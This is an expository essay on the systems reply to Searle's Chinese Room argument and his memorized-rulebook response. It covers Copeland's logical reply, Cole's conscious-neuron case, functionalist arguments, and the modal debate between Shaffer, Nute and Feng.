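# The systems reply to the Chinese Room and Searle's memorized-rulebook response

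## What is the systems reply, and what argument does it answer?

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether running a computer program could be enough for understanding a language. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook for handling the symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program, since the man does everything the computer does.

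The systems reply was one of the first objections to Searle's Chinese Room argument. Its defenders agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. But they say he is only part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so the whole system would be inside him. Searle said the man still would not understand Chinese, and so neither would the system.

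The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's article alongside 27 commentaries. Philosophers still disagree about whether his argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

### Strong AI and the restaurant stories

Searle argued against strong AI, his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and has other mental states, because of that program. He accepted what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He also accepted that machines can think, since he held that human beings are machines of a kind and that they think because of the causal powers of their brains.

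Searle's example of strong AI came from Yale, where Roger Schank's group had written programs that answered questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. In one story Searle uses to explain it, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. In a second story, the customer is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and readers will say that he ate it.

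To give the same answers, a program needs stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, called this kind of knowledge about mundane situations a "script". According to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed that a machine running such a program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand stories. The systems reply defends the first claim.

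Searle said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply to any computer simulation of human mental life, however good. This claim covers far more than understanding a story about a hamburger, and his later retellings reflect that. In a 1999 summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the man's answers pass the Turing test for understanding Chinese, meaning that people who exchange messages with the room cannot tell it from a Chinese speaker.

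### Inside the room

In the 1980 version, which is more elaborate than most retellings, Searle imagines himself in the room, receiving three batches of Chinese writing that he could not tell apart from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. The first batch comes alone. The second comes with English rules for correlating its symbols with those of the first. The third comes with more English rules, which connect it to the other two batches and tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes. He recognizes the symbols only by their shapes, which is all he means by calling them "formal".

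Unknown to the man, the people outside call the first batch of symbols a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers. The man is doing the job of a computer running Schank's program.

Searle then adds a comparison case in which the same people also give the man stories and questions in English, and he answers these as any native speaker would. The programmers become so good at writing rules, and the man so good at following them, that his Chinese answers are also indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Someone who reads only the answers will find the two sets equally good. But the man knows what the English sentences mean and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean.

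Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. He agrees but considers this irrelevant, because his argument needs only clear cases. He says he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all, and the argument relies only on the contrast between English and Chinese. He also sets aside the loose sense in which people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. To contradict him, then, a defender of the systems reply has to claim that the system understands Chinese in the same sense that the man understands English.

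To *implement* a program is to carry out its steps physically, as a computer does with its circuits and the man does with pencil and paper. (Searle's word is "instantiate".) The idea of a person implementing a program is older than the Chinese Room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow to produce moves without knowing how to play, or even that the symbols were about chess. One can already ask whether the person alone is playing chess, or the person together with the instructions and the paper.

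*Syntax* is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. Searle says that the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning they appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use the machine. He often puts his conclusion in terms of *intentionality*, the philosophical term for how a belief or desire is about something. He holds that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality.

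*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of, much as anything that holds a door open can be a doorstop. A functionalist who thinks that understanding Chinese consists of running the right program seems committed to saying that a man could produce that understanding with a pencil and enough paper. Searle thought this was absurd. The systems reply lets the functionalist accept this conclusion without claiming that the man himself understands Chinese.

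### The argument in steps

With the steps spelled out, Searle's case against the claim that the machine understands runs as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that whatever runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs this program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So the program can run without producing any understanding of Chinese. **(The systems reply attacks this step.)**
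5. So running a program is not enough for understanding, and strong AI is false.

Defenders of the systems reply accept step 3 but deny that step 4 follows from it. They say that when the program runs in the room, something other than the man understands Chinese.

Searle justifies the move by identifying himself with the computer. "In the Chinese case the computer is me," he writes, and where the computer is some other device, it has nothing more than he has. If the man is the whole computer, then his failure to understand is the computer's failure, and step 4 follows. The systems reply holds that the man is only a component of the computer, so Searle has drawn a conclusion about the whole computer after examining only one part.

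The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more compact version with two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any computing system running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that strong AI is false. No step is missing, so the disagreement is over what "Searle could run the program" means. A defender of the systems reply will say that Searle runs it only in the sense that he carries out its instructions, and that strong AI's claim is about the computing system made up of the man and everything he works with. Step 2 above contains the same ambiguity, and critics have pressed hard on whether it makes Searle's argument invalid.

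Searle later restated his argument without the room. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1990 version holds that programs are syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so programs are not sufficient for minds. The thought experiment usually serves to support the third premise. The systems reply therefore still matters to this version, though less directly, because if the room might contain something that understands Chinese, the thought experiment is poor evidence that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

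### The reply and its parts

In Searle's account, defenders of the reply agree that the man in the room does not understand the story, but say that he is "merely part of a whole system" and that this larger system understands it. The system they credit with understanding consists of the man, a large ledger containing the rules, a lot of scratch paper and pencils for calculations, and "data banks" of Chinese symbols.

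People usually illustrate the reply by comparing the man to a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the part that carries out instructions. The ledger corresponds to the stored program, the scratch paper to the memory that holds intermediate results, and the data banks to the database. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Ned Block counts even more as part of the system, including the doors through which symbols enter and leave. In the passage reprinted in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, he points out that the CPU is one chip among many on a computer's main circuit board. Block says that if there are ever computers that think, their CPUs will be parts of thinking systems but will not themselves think.

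The man does the job of a CPU, but unlike a CPU, he is conscious and understands the English in which his rules are written. The philosopher Margaret Boden saw this difference as a reason to distrust the thought experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that it asks readers to take the viewpoint of the one who carries out the program, so they naturally miss the larger picture. Her warning is fair, but it leaves open whether the system as a whole understands anything. So far, the systems reply identifies where understanding might be, but a further reason is needed to believe that it is there.

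The systems reply is about the room exactly as Searle described it, with the same man and the same ledger, so Searle could not dismiss it as a change of subject. Some other objections alter the setup. Defenders of the "robot reply", for example, want to put the computer in a body with cameras and limbs. This grants that the program alone, in a closed room, would not understand, which defenders of the systems reply do not concede.

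### What was it that would understand?

Searle's own definition of strong AI attributes understanding to the *programmed computer*, which includes a memory holding the program as well as a processor. On this definition, the systems reply restates what strong AI had claimed from the start, rather than retreating to "the system" after Searle had shown that the man does not understand Chinese. But Searle also complains in his abstract that strong AI "is not about machines but about programs", which makes it less clear that the original claim was about the whole system.

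Schank was also inconsistent about what did the understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a 1978 paper of his credits the group's computer with understanding in its title and the program, SAM, in its text. Three years earlier, Schank and Abelson had described SAM as a program "capable of using scripts to understand" while also writing of an "understanding system", and Schank (1975), in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, discussed what it would take to build a real one. It seems unlikely that he was choosing between rival theories, since before Searle nobody had much reason to care whether the computer, the program or the system understood. In 1980 Schank conceded that none of his group's programs truly understood yet, and he credited the understanding in the Chinese Room to whoever had written the rules.

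The choice matters, though, because the man is a fair test of a claim about the processor but not of one about the whole computer. It is unclear what would test a claim about the program, since a program can sit unread in a ledger, where it presumably understands nothing. Some critics of Searle have therefore proposed that the running program creates a further mind, and that this mind understands, rather than the man or the whole collection of man and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply and treats it separately from the systems reply, although several philosophers have supported both.

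### Who has defended it

Searle labels each objection with the place where he heard it, and he labels the systems reply "Berkeley", his own university. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy appears to be mistaken in saying that he associates it with Yale, a label he gives to the robot reply and one other objection. John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, also calls the systems reply "the Berkeley answer" in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He sided with it then and again in his 1989 *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*.

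Block was one of the first to argue for the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists as supporters the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor, John Haugeland, Georges Rey and Jack Copeland, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Their views differ. Dennett, Fodor and Rey have at one time or another also endorsed the robot reply, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the room already understands. Copeland's support is more limited than the others'. His main point is that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out understanding in the system, and someone can accept that without believing that the system understands Chinese.

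## If the man does not understand Chinese, does it follow that the system does not?

Copeland's point concerns only the logic of Searle's argument, so readers can test it without deciding what understanding is. An argument is valid when its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. Searle argues from the premise that the man does not understand Chinese to the conclusion that the system containing him does not. Copeland holds that the premise could be true and the conclusion false, which would make the argument invalid.

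### Joe Soap and Bill the cleaner

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland (1993) calls the man in the room Joe Soap. When asked, Joe says that carrying out the program by hand has not enabled him to understand the questions.

Copeland thinks the story has two main characters and that Searle has questioned only one of them. The other is the System, which produces the answers, and Joe is just a cog in it. Asking the System wouldn't settle anything, since it would reply in fluent Chinese that it understands perfectly well, and the dispute is over whether to believe such replies. But Joe's "no" tells us only about Joe. Copeland sets out the inference roughly like this:

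- **Premise:** Joe will never come to understand the Chinese input by manipulating symbols, however much of it he does.
- **Conclusion:** The System will never come to understand the Chinese input through Joe's manipulating symbols, however much of it he does.

He then gives the parallel argument that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for hasn't either. The premise may well be true and the conclusion false, since the company's sales department could be shipping pyjamas there every week.

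The parallel shows that the form of Searle's argument alone does not guarantee its conclusion. He has one defence left, since some inferences from part to whole hold because of the property involved. If Bill weighs 80 kilograms, the company's staff together weigh at least 80 kilograms. Searle could say that a lack of understanding carries over from the man to the system in a way that a lack of pyjama sales does not, but he would have to explain why.

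### Is this just the systems reply again?

Copeland distinguishes his objection from the systems reply. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question by assuming what is in dispute. His own objection is only that Searle's conclusion does not follow, which someone can say while still believing the conclusion. Copeland himself agrees with Searle that a system running Schank's SAM would understand nothing, but he thinks the Chinese Room argument does not show this.

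Block similarly divides the systems reply into a negative and a positive component. The negative component is only an objection to Searle's inference. Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never did, and likewise a system that includes Bill may understand Chinese even if he does not. The positive component is the further claim that the whole system does understand. Block cites Copeland for the negative component, although Copeland's article had criticized an earlier chapter of Block's for giving the question-begging reply. The negative component is enough to counter Searle's argument, but defending strong AI also requires the positive one, which needs separate evidence.

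Copeland had named his objection the "logical reply" to distinguish it from the systems reply. The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, doubts that this distinction achieves much. He argues that if we take the systems reply to say that intelligence *could* reside in the whole system, it already includes the logical reply. On his reading, Copeland has merely given a cautious version of the systems reply and has interpreted the original too narrowly.

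This is reasonable as a point about labels. Block uses one name for both components, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Copeland "appears to endorse the Systems Reply" based on a passage where he denies only that one claim entails another. But "could" is ambiguous. It may mean that Searle's argument has not ruled out understanding in the system, which is all that Copeland says. Or it may mean that such a system can in fact understand, which is a substantial claim about minds that needs its own support. The distinction is worth keeping whichever name one prefers, because Searle's complaint about begging the question has some force against someone who makes the second claim without argument, but none against someone who makes only the first.

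### Is a company a fair comparison?

Damper also attacks the comparison with a company, in a later version where Copeland calls the man Clerk and points out that Clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan although his organization has some. Damper replies that company law creates such organizations to act as proxies for individuals, and that this is nothing like the Chinese Room. A company can own assets in Japan because the law allows it to, but no law could make a room understand Chinese.

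He is right about the difference, but the inference is still invalid. One case with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that a form of argument is invalid, regardless of how the whole got its powers. Examples that don't involve law are easy to find. For instance, a car can carry a family to the seaside, although its steering wheel cannot.

The objection is stronger against a reader who concludes from Copeland's parallel that the room probably does understand. We know how a company acquires assets that its cleaner lacks, but we have no comparable account of how the room would acquire an understanding that Joe lacks, and the parallel does not provide one.

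Another difference may help Searle more. Bill the cleaner has nothing to do with sales, whereas Joe carries out every step of the program. If Bill were the only person who had ever worked for the company, and he had never dealt with an order from Korea, we would have good reason to think the company had never sold anything there. Selling consists of things that somebody has to do, and only Bill could have done them. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding Chinese is like that, so that if anything understands Chinese, whoever carries out the steps must understand it.

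A case about understanding itself would be a better test than one about pyjamas, and Cole (1984) had already offered one in *Thought and thought experiments*. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, each neuron is fully aware of being doused with neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons), of firing, and of squirting neurotransmitters at its neighbors. None of the neurons understands English, and they would find it implausible that their collective activity produced a mind that does. They would be wrong, because Cole understands English. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, that would not show that Cole did, or that he knew no English.

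Cole makes his neurons conscious so that one of them can be in the same position as the man in the room. A conscious neuron could honestly report that it does its job, understands no English and sees no sign of anyone who does. An ordinary neuron doesn't understand English either, but it can't report this. The conscious neuron's report would be accurate about itself, but it would not be evidence about whether Cole understands English. Cole concludes that we should not trust the intuitions of whatever implements a system about what the whole system can do.

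If Searle objected that each neuron does only a small part of the work while the man does all of it, he would conflict with his own claim that dividing up the work makes no difference. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall of English speakers who do the jobs of the units in a neural network, and said the outcome would be the same as with one man and a rulebook. Copeland grants that nobody in the gym would learn Chinese, but denies that this shows the whole set-up could not. He finds the mistaken inference even more glaring here than in the original room.

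Cole's case shows that a whole can understand a language that none of its working parts understands. Understanding is unlike weight in this respect, so the nature of understanding alone does not let Searle infer that the system fails to understand Chinese because the man does. The case does not show that the room understands anything, because we already know that Cole understands English, and nobody has that kind of independent knowledge about the room.

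### When properties pass from part to whole

Logicians call the general mistake the fallacy of composition. In the form given by Fallacy Files' *Composition*, someone argues that an object has a property because all its parts do, when the property doesn't carry over from parts to whole. Searle's argument mentions only one part, the man, but the ledger, pencils and scratch paper don't understand Chinese by themselves either. If we include them, the premise becomes that no part of the system understands Chinese.

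Arguments from parts to wholes are often good. In an example from Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy*, a desk is wooden because its writing surface, back, shelves and sides are all made of wood. But a machine whose parts are all in perfect condition may still not run, because someone has assembled it wrongly or the parts were never designed for each other. Unlike being made of wood, running depends on how the parts interact. *Distributive Fallacy* calls properties that depend on such interaction "emergent". *The Fallacies of Composition and Division Revisited* gives two criteria for deciding whether a property carries over to the whole, namely whether it depends on structure and whether it is absolute or relative. "Light" is relative because it means light for a thing of some kind, and many light bricks can make a heavy wall.

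Understanding seems to be a property like running, which a whole can have even if its parts don't, rather than one like being made of wood. Functionalists have to accept this, because they hold that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do together. Searle agrees, at least about brains. In the 1990 article he writes that lower-level processes in neurons cause higher-level mental phenomena, and he accepts that a large enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, as a whole brain does. He calls this "a possibility", but adds that it has "nothing to do with computation".

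Searle accepts that a whole can understand what its parts do not. He believes that the parts of a brain produce understanding through their biochemical interactions, and that following a program does not produce it. He may be right about programs, but the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't establish that he is.

### What Searle would have to add

An invalid argument can usually be made valid by writing in the missing premise. For Searle's original argument, the repaired version might be:

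1. The man runs the program and does not understand Chinese.
2. If the man runs the program and does not understand Chinese, then running the program is not enough to make anything understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough to make anything understand Chinese.

The premise has to include the word "anything" because ruling out understanding only in the whole system would leave other possibilities open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that critics who accept that the man understands no Chinese can still attribute the understanding to something larger than him, smaller than him or simply different from him.

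The argument is now valid, so whether it succeeds depends on step 2. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer 2009) reaches nearly the same premise more formally. Shaffer lists the facts of the story, including that the man knows no Chinese and that he handles the symbols as a fluent speaker would, and grants that they could all be true together. From these facts, he says, Searle may conclude that the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach the general conclusion, Searle also needs the premise that if the man lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer finds no substantive argument for this premise in Searle's work.

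Shaffer goes further and argues that the premise is false. He describes a possible world that is like ours except that its laws of nature let meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. A man running too simple a program there would understand nothing, but a richer program would produce understanding. Searle has a fair answer. He defines strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, because thinking is nothing more than running such a program. In Shaffer's world, thinking also depends on a special law of nature, so strong AI is not obviously true even there. Shaffer's diagnosis is more convincing than his counterexample, because the premise needs an argument whether or not his imagined world refutes it.

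Searle could support the inference from the man to the system by appealing to what symbols are. In 1990 he wrote that shuffling symbols gives no access to their meanings, and that this is "as much true of the whole room" as of the man inside it. If so, the system cannot understand Chinese merely by running the program. But this is very close to the principle that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which the thought experiment was supposed to support. A reader who already accepts that principle does not need the thought experiment, and a defender of strong AI will deny that it applies to the room, for the same reasons as before.

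Searle's other option is to put the whole system inside the man, so that critics can no longer point to a ledger or a pile of paper that Searle left out. His memorized-rulebook response attempts this by having the man memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. Copeland agrees that this can make the argument valid, but only with the further premise that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. He rejects that premise.

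## What reason is there to think that the whole system understands?

Even if Searle's argument is invalid, the system may understand no more Chinese than the man does. Most of the reasons philosophers have offered for thinking that it does understand rest either on functionalism or on how good the room's answers are.

### The functionalist case

Functionalists and their rivals disagree about what makes intelligent-seeming behavior really intelligent. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's classification, behaviorists require nothing beyond the behavior, dualists require the right conscious experiences, and identity theorists require the right processes in the nervous system. Functionalists require that the right procedures or computations produce the behavior. Applied to the room, their argument runs roughly like this:

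1. To understand Chinese is to have internal states that do certain jobs, such as linking a question to a story and to stored knowledge, and producing a suitable answer.
2. The man, rulebook, stored symbols and notes together have such states.
3. So together they understand Chinese.

The man is only one part of the system. Rey called him just the system's CPU in a 1986 article on the Chinese Room, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

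Step 1 needs support, since Searle rejects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that functionalism is attractive partly because it allows creatures with a very different physiology, such as extraterrestrials, to have the same mental states as humans. If an alien without neurons could be in pain, then pain can't just be an event in human nerves. But Searle can accept this without accepting that the room understands. He allows that Martians might have minds although their brains are made of different stuff, and he compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's. He denies that running the program is enough for understanding whatever the material, and the functionalist needs that stronger claim.

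Critics had already used this flexibility against functionalism. In 1978 Block imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another from call lists, in a pattern that matched the firing of neurons in someone in pain. Would the population then be in pain? Block was also one of the first to press the systems reply. The two positions are compatible because his main concern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was conscious experience, and someone can doubt that organization is enough for pain while thinking that it is enough for understanding a language. Searle would not accept this separation, since his later work ties understanding closely to consciousness.

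Searle also objects that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn the neighborhood down. Damper takes his answer from Copeland, who distinguishes simulations that duplicate what they simulate from those that don't. Damper's example is a computerized engine management system that simulates the mechanical system it replaced and really does control the engine. He adds that this is true only if we count the sensors and the devices that adjust the fuel as part of the system. The room has real but limited input and output, since it receives and returns written Chinese, so it really answers questions. Whether it also understands them depends on whether understanding is more like controlling an engine, which a simulation can do, or more like burning, which it can't.

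### The evidence of the answers

Ray Kurzweil argues more from the system's performance than from theory. In a 2002 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". He thinks Searle comes close to contradicting himself by describing a machine that speaks Chinese but does not understand it. But this is a contradiction only if producing the right sentences is the same as speaking with understanding, which Searle denies.

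Good answers might still be evidence of understanding. Some of Searle's critics pointed out that we have little else to go on with other people. Searle replies that his argument is about what we attribute to others when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He grants that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he says we would drop the idea once we learned that a formal program explained its behavior.

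That advice is sensible for a puppet, because its movements express the puppeteer's thoughts and not its own, but it is less convincing as a general rule. A complete account of the neurons in an English speaker's head might also explain every sentence she utters without mentioning what any of them mean, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand English. *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software* (Angelica, 2001) excerpts a then-unpublished response in which Kurzweil makes a similar complaint, that Searle's argument unintentionally implies that the human brain has no understanding either. Searle would answer that neurons have causal powers that a program lacks, which returns the dispute to whether running a program is enough for understanding.

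The behavioral evidence has two other weaknesses. The answers may reflect the understanding of the engineer who wrote the rules, who knew a great deal about Chinese and restaurants, rather than any understanding in the system. Damper reports that his students are especially persuaded by the idea that any intelligence lies in the manual this engineer compiled. The strength of the evidence also depends on what questions the room can answer. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, which is weak evidence of understanding. Hours of answers to unrestricted questions would be far better evidence, but Searle never describes such a conversation.

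### Boden on persons and brains

In a 1988 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Boden discusses a variation in which Searle sits inside a robot and does the work of its brain. She says that computational psychologists do not credit the brain with "seeing bean-sprouts or understanding English", because these are "properties of people, not of brains". The brain makes it possible for a person to understand English. In her view, saying that the robot's substitute brain understands English is therefore a category mistake, because it ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have.

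If Boden is right that understanding belongs only to persons, and not to their brains, then questioning the man is a poor way to look for understanding, just as questioning a brain would be. But her point gives little support to the claim that the whole room understands. The man, rulebook and paper together are not obviously a person, so on her view a defender of the systems reply has to show that they amount to one, or to something near enough. A robot that moves about and acts on what it sees looks like a better candidate, and Boden has endorsed a version of the robot reply.

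### The charge of begging the question

Searle asks what independent grounds anyone has for saying that anything in his example understands Chinese. The only grounds he can find are that the input and output match those of a Chinese speaker, and that a program leads from one to the other. But he designed the example to show that the right input, output and program are not enough. He says his opponents are "insisting without argument" that the system must understand. He also rejects any appeal to the Turing test, because whether that test is adequate is part of the dispute.

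Copeland agreed with this charge in 1993, and Damper reports that he still did in 2002. The charge is fair against anyone who presents the room as proof that a program can produce understanding. It is less fair against someone who already accepts functionalism for other reasons and then works out what it implies about the room. That person still has to give those reasons, though, and the alien example is too weak to be one of them.

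Searle is open to a similar charge. His example makes it plausible that a *man* can have the right input, output and program and still not understand. But the dispute is over whether a *system* can, so he can't assume this.

### Stomachs and thermostats

Searle has a further argument, which is that the reasons for crediting the system with understanding would prove far too much. (He also finds it implausible on its face that adding bits of paper to a man could produce understanding, a point he and Dennett argued over in 1982.) It goes like this:

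1. According to the systems reply, we should say that something understands because it has a certain sort of input and output with a program in between.
2. At some level of description the stomach processes information, and it runs any number of programs.
3. So we should say that the stomach understands, and likewise the heart and the liver.
4. That is absurd, so we should reject the reason given in step 1.

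An obvious objection is that the Chinese system takes in information while the stomach takes in food. Searle answers that, for the man, neither the Chinese nor the food contains information, since the Chinese is "just so many meaningless squiggles". The information exists only for the programmers and interpreters outside, who could treat his digestion as information too.

Searle thinks some AI researchers had already accepted consequences of this kind. In 1979 McCarthy wrote that machines "as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle asks what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He also argues that a science of the mind must explain what distinguishes minds from livers and thermostats, and that it can't do this if nearly everything has a mind. He thinks the distinction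 has to lie in the systems themselves, because if it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

McCarthy's claim is weaker than Searle's version of it. McCarthy says that a thermostat "can be said to have beliefs", and Searle takes him to mean that it has them in exactly the sense that our spouses and children do. Searle also admits that he is asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs. Most readers will agree with him about thermostats, but other simple machines are harder to judge. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) discusses pocket calculators, which seem to calculate but not to perceive anything. He thinks it is at least as reasonable to conclude that calculating does not require perception as to conclude that calculators don't really calculate because they don't perceive.

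### Does "the right organization" draw the line?

A functionalist can answer that Searle's standard in step 1 is too loose. Nobody holds that just any program produces understanding. Hauser states the doctrine as "whatever 'rightly' computes is thinking," and the word "rightly" limits it to the right kind of computation. The program in the room takes a story and a question about it and produces the answer a Chinese speaker would give. Digestion does nothing like this, whatever programs the stomach may run, so the reason for crediting the room with understanding does not apply to the stomach.

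Searle's remark about interpretation may seem to block this answer, since an ingenious enough observer could perhaps read a digesting stomach as answering questions about hamburgers. Searle later went further, claiming that everything is a digital computer at some level of description. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, points out that if this were true, the theory that the mind is a computer would have no content, because a train, a tree and a bumblebee would be computers too. Müller doubts Searle's claim.

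There is good reason to doubt Searle's claim that a stomach also runs programs. A system runs a program only if its states cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, and the pattern must also hold for inputs the system could have received but didn't. The room passes this test, because a different question would lead the man to different rules and a different answer. The stomach fails it, because an observer who wanted to find Chinese answers there would have to know them already and invent a new code for each one. Shaffer similarly rejects Searle's view that we impose syntax on systems by interpreting them. He says that what matters about syntax is structure, and that structures are as real as anything else.

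Organization therefore distinguishes the room from the stomach in a principled way that doesn't depend on the observer. It does not yet distinguish what has a mind from what doesn't, which is what Searle asked for. Functionalists can say that a mind needs the right organization, but they still have to say which organization that is. For example, they have to say whether Schank's scripts are enough or whether the program must reproduce what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain. If they define the right program as whichever one produces understanding, they have explained nothing. The thermostat raises the same difficulty. A functionalist can say that it has no beliefs because none of its states interact with desires and other beliefs in the way that ours do, but must then say how much interaction is enough.

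Searle's own criterion for having a mind is no clearer. He says that only something with the causal powers of a brain can have a mind, but Hauser finds "causal powers of a brain" ambiguous. If it means the power to produce a mind, the principle is trivially true, and assuming that computers lack this power begs the question. If it means all the causal powers that brains have, the principle doesn't follow from the fact that brains cause minds. An atomic bomb can kill people, but so can dynamite, so killing people doesn't require all the power of an atomic bomb. Damper cites a similar point from Haugeland, who agrees that a thinking machine needs the right causal powers and regards serious AI as a proposal about what kind of powers those are. So each side describes in general terms what separates minds from everything else, without a detailed account.

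### Shaffer's possible world and Nute's reply

Shaffer tries to rescue the systems reply by having its defenders claim less. He sets out Searle's argument in nine steps. The first six are the facts of the story, from the man's ignorance of Chinese (step 1) to his fluent-looking handling of the symbols (step 6). The argument then continues:

7. If 1–6 could all be true together, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.
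8. 1–6 could all be true together.
9. So syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer finds two ordinary versions of the systems reply. In one, defenders reject step 8 because they think a man who did all this would in some sense know Chinese, which contradicts step 1. In the other, more typical version, they accept step 8 but reject step 7 because they think the room understands even though the man doesn't. Shaffer thinks both versions beg the question. Their only support is that the operations of the man, or of the whole room, have the same structure as a native speaker's, and the two sides disagree about whether structure is enough.

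His own version requires only that syntax *could* be sufficient for meaning. He takes step 7 to rule out every possible world where meaning emerges from syntax, so he refutes it by imagining one world where a law of nature makes this happen. A functionalist can then reject Searle's argument without claiming that anything in the room understands Chinese.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replies that Shaffer has misread the scope of the crucial premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Shuyi Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, explains that one thing is sufficient for another only if it brings the other with it in every possible world. The premise therefore means that at least one possible world has the syntax without the semantics, but Shaffer takes it to mean that semantics never comes from syntax. Similarly, one damp match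 that doesn't light is enough to show that striking a match is not sufficient for getting a flame, however many dry matches light. Shaffer's world, where semantics does come from syntax, is like a dry match that lights, so it is consistent with the premise.

Feng agrees with Nute about how to read the premise but denies that this shows the premise to be true. Shaffer might mean something stronger, that syntax possibly brings semantics with it *necessarily*. In S5, a standard system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary (in symbols, ◇□p → □p), so this claim would refute step 7. But Feng thinks Shaffer cannot establish it, because Shaffer only asks us to assume such a world and says that he sees no contradiction in it. We could equally assume that Goldbach's conjecture is true (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but this would not show that it is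 even possibly true, because if it is false it is necessarily false. To show that the stronger claim about syntax is possible, Shaffer would need evidence that it is actually true, and then he wouldn't need to appeal to possible worlds. It is also doubtful that he intended the stronger claim, since in his world the link between syntax and meaning comes from that world's particular laws of nature.

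Nute seems right about what "sufficient" means, and this makes Searle's task easier, because he needs only one possible case of the program running without any understanding. But the Chinese Room may not be such a case. Searle stipulates that the man knows no Chinese, but not that nothing in the room understands it, and a defender of the systems reply will deny that the room is a case of syntax without semantics. Feng treats whether the man understands and whether there is any semantics in the imagined world as the same question, but defenders of the systems reply reject this. The more typical of the two ordinary versions therefore survives as an objection to Searle's inference, although it doesn't show that the room understands.

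### Who has to prove what?

Searle made two claims in 1980. The bolder one, which he has to prove, is that no program could ever be enough for understanding. The other is that Schank's work gave no support to the claim that a machine literally understands stories. To defend the second claim, he only needs to show that his opponents' reasons are poor, and he can be right about it even if his main argument is invalid.

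Müller reads the whole thought experiment in this second way. He accepts that what is true of the man does not carry over to the system, but he doesn't think this defeats the argument. In his view, Searle has set the task of explaining *how* a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. Before the Chinese Room, people might have assumed that a machine with good enough answers understood them, but now they need positive reasons to believe it. Damper also puts the burden on Searle's critics, but on the grounds that an argument that has provoked so much debate can't be dismissed as silly. He still thinks the argument is flawed, because the story leaves too many details for its audience to fill in.

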